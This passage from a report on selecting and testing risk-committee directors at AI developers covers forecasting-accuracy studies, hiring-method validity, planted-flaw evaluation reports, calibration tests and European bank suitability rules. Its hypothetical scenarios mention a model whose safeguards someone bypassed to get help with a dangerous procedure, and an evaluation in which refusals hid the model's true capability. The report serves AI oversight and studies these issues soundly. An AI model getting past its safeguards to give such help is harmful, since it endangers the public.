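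Giving more weight to the specialists who did well on the test questions produced better combined answers in 42 of the 49 studies, judged on questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke invented the method, and other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how well the weights work on new questions. His results show that knowing a subject does not make someone a good judge of uncertainty in it. They do not show that the knowledge is useless, because he did not test laypeople, who might have done far worse.

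### The 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, had specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute counted 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type, and then in mixed groups, revising their answers along the way. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

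The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run danger from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's forecasts. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they could not be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

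In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A developer's risk committee could easily hear both estimates from well-qualified people.

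By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from 2022. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules.

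Accuracy on these questions had no relation to a person's views on long-term risk. This limits what a committee could learn about someone like Paul Christiano, who put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% over three years. A good record on smaller questions would show that he understands what a 15% chance means, but not whether his estimate is right.

### Who foresaw the progress of AI

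The groups were not equally accurate on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned in 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
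| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups guessed too low, but the specialists gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because both groups' main mistake was to underestimate how fast AI in general would improve. If the results amount to one surprise, they favour the specialists' forecasts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, which would be correct only if the results were independent, gives about 65 to 1.

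Some of the specialists' lead on AI may have come from enthusiasm for technology, because they expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology too, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists also gave higher forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and were further from the actual amount.

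Other comparisons also favour people who know AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters hired through a forecasting company underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. The researchers' improvement is better evidence of understanding than a single good guess, because an enthusiast who never changes his mind can also be right once.

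Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is awkward for an oversight body because the managers it supervises had the best record on the pace of AI. They also had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and being right about the pace doesn't make them good judges of the danger.

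Strong evidence from hundreds of specialists in dozens of fields shows that subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good calibration. There is much less evidence that well-calibrated people make mistakes when they lack subject knowledge. That evidence covers only AI, over about five years, though AI is the technology that matters for these boards.

Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and border clashes, but past rates soon go out of date in a field that changes fast. A well-calibrated generalist on a risk committee might reason that no earlier model has crossed a danger threshold, so this one probably hasn't either. A specialist would be more likely to know what had changed since the last model.

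### AI systems as forecasters

A committee may soon be able to get calibrated forecasts without appointing a forecaster, because AI systems have become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

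A release decision needs a different kind of forecast, one that compares what would happen under each option. For example, the committee might need to know how much more likely serious misuse is if the company releases a model with ordinary safeguards instead of stricter ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and experts consulted for the post still thought the systems were worse at them than top human forecasters. The committee would also have to consider who made the system, since a developer's own model is hardly an independent source of advice on that developer's risks.

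### What a forecaster doesn't have to do

Forecasters in a tournament answer questions that someone else has written. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the organisers of the IARPA contest chose questions with clear answers that would arrive within a year, and for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Directors have none of these advantages. In the invented report, the staff's 5% was an answer to a poorly designed test, and the committee's hardest job was to notice that.

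The dangers that matter most to a risk committee are also much less likely than 10%. If nothing happens, someone who said 5% scores 0.0025 and someone who said 0.1% scores almost zero, so it would take a great many questions to show which was the better judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because the stakes are enormous and the feedback is slow.

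A forecast doesn't set a limit on risk either. Suppose the 5% in the invented report is right, delaying the release would cost the company $20 million, and releasing a model over the threshold would do $200 million of harm on average. The expected harm is $10 million, so going ahead looks reasonable. If the harm would be $2 billion, the expected harm is $100 million and the committee should delay. The company should tolerate a risk of up to 10% in the first case and only 1% in the second. Forecasting skill doesn't help the directors choose between the two harm figures, and the choice may depend on whether they count harm to people outside the company.

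None of these researchers tested whether good forecasters make good directors. A Telling the Future post, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), suggests that the real difficulty may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. Using them in a boardroom also takes some courage. A director who raises an estimate from 5% to 30% shortly before a launch has to tell the chief executive and then vote for a delay, while a tournament forecaster loses nothing by making the same change and may move up the leaderboard.

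## How a committee can test for each kind of competence

To find out what a candidate or sitting member can do, a committee has to give them some of the work and look at the results. Forecasting records and career histories don't show how a director would handle a release report. The committee should test technical knowledge and risk competence separately, because strength in one can hide weakness in the other when they are judged together.

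Boards already use some of these methods, while others are proposals that a committee would have to try out first.

| Method | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability interview | Experience and willingness to challenge | In use for directors of European banks |
| Skills matrix | Balance of the whole board | In use at European banks |
| Report with planted flaws | Technical knowledge | Proposal, based on the work samples employers use |
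| Interval test | Calibration | Tried on managers, a proposal for choosing directors |
| Timed scenario | Risk competence | Proposal |
| Structured interview about stopping something | Risk competence | Common hiring method, a proposal for this purpose |
| Rule for counting strong members | Gaps in the group | Proposal |

### What research on hiring found

Psychologists judge a hiring method by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

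Employers mostly hire people who scored well, so these studies cover a narrow range of scores, and the method looks weaker than it would across all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier researchers had often adjusted it too far. Its revised figures are typically 0.10 to 0.20 lower. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability.

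These correlations are modest. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker 64% of the time with a structured interview, 63% with a knowledge test and 61% with a work sample, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Combining two methods with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33 would raise this to 68% if they measured entirely different things.

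The figures may be lower for directors, because they come from ordinary jobs and directors have no supervisor to rate their performance. Sackett's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, stresses that results vary widely around each average. It is also unclear whether structured interviews work as well for experienced applicants as for beginners. A board's shortlist also covers a narrow range of candidates, since everyone on it has had a distinguished career.

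*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to the 2022 study, points out that an interview is a method, not a skill, and can be used to measure almost anything. That matters more here than the ranking, because a structured interview about leadership style might be excellent of its kind and reveal nothing about how a candidate handles risk.

### A report with planted flaws

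To test technical knowledge, a committee can give the candidate a short report like those it receives before a release, with faults a specialist has deliberately added. The candidate has 90 minutes to find the faults, explain which could overturn the report's conclusion, and describe what the staff should do to settle the matter.

The invented report on biological weapons would work with a few changes. The model still answers 96 of 200 questions correctly, which is 48% against a threshold of 60%. The staff now disclose, in a note on method, that the model declined to answer 40 questions and that they marked those as wrong. Of the 160 questions it attempted, it got 96 right, which is exactly 60%. The report also gives the date of the tests on one page and, several pages later, the date training finished. Training finished after the tests, so the staff tested a different version of the model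 from the one they want to release.

A third flaw should point the other way and make the model look more dangerous. For example, some of the questions might have been on the internet before the model was trained, which would raise its score. A candidate who lists this as a reason for delay has found the flaw but misunderstood its effect. The report should also contain something that looks odd but is correct, so that candidates who object to everything lose marks. One example is the seven-point margin of error, which is right for 200 questions.

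Outside specialists should write the marking scheme before they see any answers, and give most of the marks for finding the two faults that could change the decision. Two of the specialists should mark each set of answers separately, without knowing who wrote it. If they often disagree, the scheme is too vague to use.

The committee also has to check that the test works. It could give the test to ten people who evaluate AI models for a living and ten senior executives who have never worked on AI. If the specialists don't do clearly better, the test is probably measuring patience or familiarity with board papers.

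Going by the hiring figures, a written knowledge test would predict performance slightly better than a work sample, and it is cheaper, so a committee could use one as a first step. But questions about methods of testing AI go out of date quickly, and a candidate can learn the word "elicitation" and still not notice when a percentage obscures 40 refusals.

Asking a candidate to find the faults in a report tests only the specialty that report covers. A candidate who finds every fault may know nothing about biology or computer security, so a committee that needs those subjects has to set a separate exercise for each.

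### Ten questions with ranges

In an interval test, the candidate answers each question with a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure.

When researchers ask people for 90% ranges, the average person's ranges contain the truth only about half the time, according to Quartz's *How to overcome overconfidence bias*. The business professors Russo and Schoemaker questioned 1,000 American and European managers, who were right only 30% to 60% of the time, according to the magazine Baseline. In *Don't trust management forecasts*, Klement recalls only two people in his career who got nine or ten right on such a quiz. He got five or six the first time.

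Suppose a committee asks a candidate to answer ten questions with 90% ranges, and the candidate passes if at least eight ranges contain the truth. A calibrated person would pass 93% of the time, while someone whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time.

So a committee can't decide on the basis of ten questions alone. If half the candidates were calibrated and half were of the 70% type, a pass would only raise the chance that a candidate is calibrated from 50% to 71%. A fail would lower it to 10%, so a fail is much more informative than a pass. Asking more questions helps a great deal.

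| Questions and pass mark | Ranges hold 90% of the time | 80% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 8 right | 93% pass | 68% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 questions, 16 right | 96% pass | 63% | 24% | Under 1% |
| 50 questions, 42 right | 94% pass | 31% | 2% | Almost none |

The 50-question version in the bottom row is a usable test for gross and moderate overconfidence, though nearly a third of people whose ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time would still pass. At two minutes a question, it takes an hour and 40 minutes.

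Candidates can cheat on the simple version of an 80% test by giving eight enormous ranges and two tiny ones, as Quartz's *A tool to practice overcoming "the mother of all biases"* explains. Scoring the width as well fixes this. A standard formula for 90% ranges takes the width and, if the true answer lies outside the range, adds 20 times the distance by which the range missed it. Lower scores are better. If the true answer is 48%, the range 40–60 scores 20 and the range 0–100 scores 100. The range 50–55 scores 45, which is 5 for its width plus 40 for missing by two points. A candidate who gave nine ranges of 0–100 and one tiny one would average at least 90 and rank near the bottom.

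If the questions are about AI, such as the scores of older models on published tests, the width of the ranges also helps to separate the two kinds of competence. A cautious insurer who knows little about AI would give wide ranges that usually contain the truth, while an overconfident machine-learning professor would give narrow ranges that often miss it. How often the ranges contain the truth measures calibration, and among calibrated people, narrower ranges indicate more knowledge. Roger Cooke's scoring of scientists separates accuracy from informativeness in much the same way.

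A committee could test sitting members without an examination by having each one predict ranges for ten of the results before the staff test each new model. With four releases a year, the committee would have 40 answers from each member on the subject it oversees.

### A decision with half the facts

Nobody has to decide anything in an interval test. A timed scenario adds that part.

Suppose a model has been on sale for nine days when, on Friday afternoon, a university laboratory reports that someone bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained detailed help with a dangerous procedure. There are two similar reports, and it is unclear whether they come from the same user. New facts arrive every half hour for two hours, and the candidate may ask the staff two questions each time. After each update, the candidate writes down an estimate of the chance that the safeguards have failed generally.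 They must also choose whether to leave the model on sale, restrict it or withdraw it, and record what would change their mind.

In the third instalment, someone playing the chief executive calls to say that the team is confident and an important customer is about to sign. The call contains no evidence, so the candidate's estimate should barely change. Boeing's directors received similar assurances during the four months between the two 737 MAX crashes.

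The staff should also hand over a list of possible explanations that leaves out an obvious one, such as an employee leaking the method. *Managing Overconfidence*, an article by Russo and Schoemaker in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains why. Researchers showed hospitality managers a list of causes of a problem after removing six of the original twelve. If the managers had had all the causes in mind, they would have moved the probability of the missing six to "all other", but they moved very little of it there. Risk committees mostly work from lists that other people have drawn up, so a director who asks what is missing is valuable.

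Markers should decide beforehand what earns credit. Good candidates ask early who has the authority to withdraw the model, set a time by which they will decide even if the facts are incomplete, and tell the people who need to know. Markers should ignore how the scenario ends, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. They could write two endings, one harmless and one serious, and choose one at random after the candidate has finished.

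Defying an actor has no consequences, so a candidate who does it easily may still give way to a real chief executive they have worked with for three years.

### An interview about stopping something

A committee has to judge a candidate's nerve from their past. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions in the same order, and the interviewers score each answer separately against examples agreed in advance. To test nerve, they would ask about a time the candidate decided to stop or delay something that other people wanted.

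The interviewers could ask what the candidate stopped, what they knew at the time, who was against stopping it and what was lost as a result. They should then ask what evidence would have led the candidate to let it go ahead. The most revealing question is probably about a time the candidate should have stopped something and didn't. Someone who has run large organisations for 20 years and can't think of one either has forgotten or isn't being frank.

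Vas Narasimhan of Anthropic's committee would have many cancelled drugs to discuss. An academic has fewer such decisions to describe, but might have withdrawn a paper or refused to sign off on a colleague's result.

Candidates rehearse their stories about stopping a project, so the interviewers should speak to someone who argued against the candidate at the time. The interviewers also can't check whether stopping was right, because a cancelled drug harms nobody, whether or not it was safe, so they have to judge the candidate's reasoning.

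A committee should combine the results of these exercises into one rating for technical knowledge and one for risk competence, and look again wherever two results conflict. If it instead required candidates to pass every test, it would reject good candidates too often. With three tests that each wrongly fail a good candidate 10% of the time, and independent errors, 27% of good candidates would fail at least one (1 − 0.9³).

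### How European supervisors assess bank directors

Banks in the European Union already have to assess each director and then the board as a group. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and under its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), the bank is primarily responsible for the assessment, at the start and afterwards. The supervisor checks the assessment and can object. The ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026) reminds banks to report immediately any new fact that could materially affect a director's suitability.

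Two other EU bodies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the securities regulator ESMA, write the detailed criteria. They proposed a revision in February and took comments until May (EBA, 2026). Their 2021 guidelines remain in force until the new ones replace them.

The EBA's *Draft Joint Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability of Members* (2026) say that banks should look beyond a person's degree and years in a job to what the person did there and how complex the business was. Directors who supervise managers must be able to challenge them constructively, a skill they may have learned in an academic post or by managing, supervising or controlling any kind of firm. A professor could therefore qualify, which is harder under the Federal Reserve's definition of a risk expert.

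The regulators also list 16 skills that banks should consider, from decisiveness to resistance to stress. One of them, listed under customer and quality orientation, applies directly to an AI developer's board. It is to withhold consent to a product when the director can't gauge its risks because of a "lack of understanding of the architecture, principles or basic assumptions".

In a parallel set of draft standards, the EBA would make large banks assess directors' independence of mind, which is different from having no ties to the company. A bank would have to judge whether each director can present their own views, challenge proposed decisions and ask probing questions (Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, 2026, *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*). The scenario and the interview would test much of the same. Banks could largely choose their own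 method, and could use certificates, references, questionnaires and interviews.

For the group assessment, a bank compares what its board knows with what it needs to know, using either the EBA's skills matrix template or its own method. Under the draft, enough members must know each subject "to allow a discussion of decisions to be made", so one expert among laypeople isn't enough. The bank records the gaps and what it will do about them. Large banks repeat the assessment at least once a year and smaller ones at least every two years. Supervisors may interview directors and observe board meetings.

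The results look less impressive than the procedure. Germany's competence rule has barely changed which banks have the weakest boards. The ECB's guides also have limited force. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports that a bank's departure from a guide should not by itself cause the supervisor to react. The EBA may also soften the new suitability guidelines before it finishes them. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) reports that the EBA softened the companion guidelines on internal governance after complaints that the draft was too prescriptive.

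AI developers have no supervisor that checks their directors in this way, but Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation could appoint an observer of its own. The observer could sit through four meetings of a risk committee and note which members asked questions, whether any question changed the outcome, and who spoke after the chief executive had given an opinion.

### A matrix that hides a gap

Suppose a committee of five rates each member from 0 to 3. A member rated 0 has no working knowledge, and a member rated 1 can follow a specialist's explanation. A member rated 2 can find the weak point in an argument without help and lead the committee's questioning. A member rated 3 could have done the work themselves.

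| Member | Technical knowledge | Risk competence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Both averages are at least 1, so this committee would meet a requirement for an average of 1. But nobody on it can lead on risk, and members who score 1 can't together replace one who scores 3. All five would follow an explanation of why 5% might be too high, and none would think to ask for one.

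A rule that counts strong members works better. It could require at least two members rated 2 or higher on each competence, and no member rated 0 on either. The table applies this rule to four committees and lists the members in the same order in both ratings columns.

| Committee | Technical knowledge | Risk competence | Averages | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 and 1.0 | Fails, with nobody strong on risk |
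| Two camps | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.4 and 1.4 | Fails, with four members at 0 on something |
| One star | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 and 1.4 | Fails, with one strong member |
| Mixed | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 and 1.6 | Passes |

All four committees would pass if judged by their average scores. The rule rejects the one that depends on a single brilliant member, who may be ill, have a conflict of interest or be wrong. It also rejects the committee made up only of specialists, because its technical and risk experts can't understand each other.

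Requiring two strong members also protects against bad ratings. If 20% of the people a committee rates as strong are not, a board with one such member has a 20% chance of having no strong member. With two, the chance falls to 4% if the rating errors are independent. They won't be if the same interviewer overrated both candidates because they were charming.

A two-person committee like Anthropic's could pass only if both members were strong on both competences. Such people are rare, so in practice the rule would force the company to appoint more members. The ban on zeros also rests on argument rather than data, since nobody has measured how much worse a committee does when its risk expert can't follow the technical discussion. A company might reasonably accept one zero for an exceptional person, as long as it records the exception and sets a date for ending it.

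### Training and hired advisers

Training can probably raise a score from 0 to 1. A director could learn in a few days what a capability test is, why several attempts matter and how safeguards fail. Similarly, under the European draft, a bank may appoint and train somebody whose shortcomings are easy to fix, but has to turn down or replace somebody with larger ones. Under the parallel standards, the training must be complete within six months.

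Training also improves calibration. The 45-minute course in the IARPA tournament improved forecasts for months. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who builds risk models, starts each project with a half-day workshop in which participants answer general-knowledge questions until their confidence is more realistic, according to Baseline. INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence* describes an even simpler technique, which is to prompt people to consider what information they are missing. A committee could do this at the start of every discussion of a release, at no cost. It would be fairer to train candidates before testing them, because ordinary managers do so badly on interval tests that the committee might otherwise fail almost everybody.

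Clifford Rossi, a former chief risk officer in Citigroup's consumer lending business, doubts that training can do much more. In *Are Board Risk Committees Up to the Task* (2024), he classified the backgrounds of the 58 risk committee members at the ten largest US banks. About a third had no direct experience of banking, whether in risk, regulation or business. He writes that no amount of training will turn such a person into a risk expert, and that relying on one or two members to ask the hard questions is unwise. He wants the seats reserved for people with proven experience of managing bank risk.

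Rossi is giving a practitioner's judgement and reports no test of training. He is also recommending people with careers like his own. His claim still fits the rating scale, because a course can teach people to follow an argument about risk but can't give them the years of seeing estimates go wrong that would help them spot a bad one unaided.

Hired advisers can fill more of a technical gap. An outside specialist could have told the former insurer in the invented report that "seven points" was the answer to a different question. But the adviser has to be in the room or have broad instructions, because one asked only to check the margin of error will correctly confirm that it is seven points.

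An adviser's value also depends on what the committee does with the advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser catches 80% of serious faults. If members can't judge the warnings and act on them only half the time, they stop 40% of the bad releases. If they understand the warnings well enough to act 90% of the time, they stop 72%. This is why technical help works better for a committee whose members score one than for a committee whose members score zero. A committee could measure the effect by having its members do the planted-flaw exercise once alone and once with their usual adviser, using a different report each time.

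The committee should choose the adviser and pay them from its own budget, because an adviser whom management selects may want to be selected again. Since the field is small, the committee should also ask about the adviser's ties and perhaps rotate between two advisers.

Advisers are a poor substitute for risk competence. A consultant can estimate a risk, list the scenarios that staff left out, or add up the risk of a year's releases, but the directors still have to decide how much risk to accept and tell the chief executive. The bank HBOS relied on skilled staff to make up for an inexperienced risk director, but those staff left, and an adviser can leave even faster.

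### Who runs the tests and who would take them

Management shouldn't run the tests, because it would be choosing the people who oversee it. The trust is the natural body to run them at Anthropic, and the foundation at OpenAI. Neither needs to mark the technical exercise itself. Each could hire two markers who work for different employers and have no stake in the developer. Under the European draft, the members of a nomination committee should collectively know enough about the business to judge what the board requires, and this is a reasonable standard for the trustees too.

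Individual results should stay private, or few people would agree to take part. The company could publish the method, the matrix without names, and any gaps it has found, with a target date for filling each one. Investors and regulators would learn more from that than from a summary of a director's career.

Prominent candidates, such as a former central banker or the head of a large company, may refuse to be tested because they are used to being asked for advice rather than for answers to 50 quiz questions. Yet bank directors in Europe go through interviews, checks of their criminal records over ten years and a review that can last four months. The four exercises would take about six hours in total, which is short compared with the time a serious risk committee member would spend on the job each month.

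The burden is smaller if the committee tests only the skills that a candidate's career hasn't already shown. Zico Kolter hardly needs to prove that he understands a language model, so he could skip the planted flaws and take only the scenario and the interview. Narasimhan could take the planted flaws and skip the other two. The sitting members should go first and show candidates their own scores, which would make the exercise look less like an examination and more like the committee's normal practice. Some good people will still refuse, which isn't evidence of incompetence. But with a pool this small, the committee has to weigh losing them against the chance of appointing somebody who can't do the work.

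Candidates can also prepare for work samples and knowledge tests, and practice improves their scores more than their general ability. That does little harm, since a candidate who practises finding faults in evaluation reports is learning the job. Preparation becomes a problem if candidates memorise a list of standard questions or hear about the faults from the previous candidate. The specialists should write a new report each time and plant faults that a reader can find only by comparing two pages, like the mismatched dates.

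Candidates could easily cheat on a take-home version by giving the report to an AI model and handing in its list of faults. Holding the test in a supervised room prevents this. Alternatively, the committee could let every candidate use the same model, then question each one for 20 minutes about its list. Directors will read real reports with such help, so the committee needs to know whether they can tell which of the model's objections matter and which are wrong.
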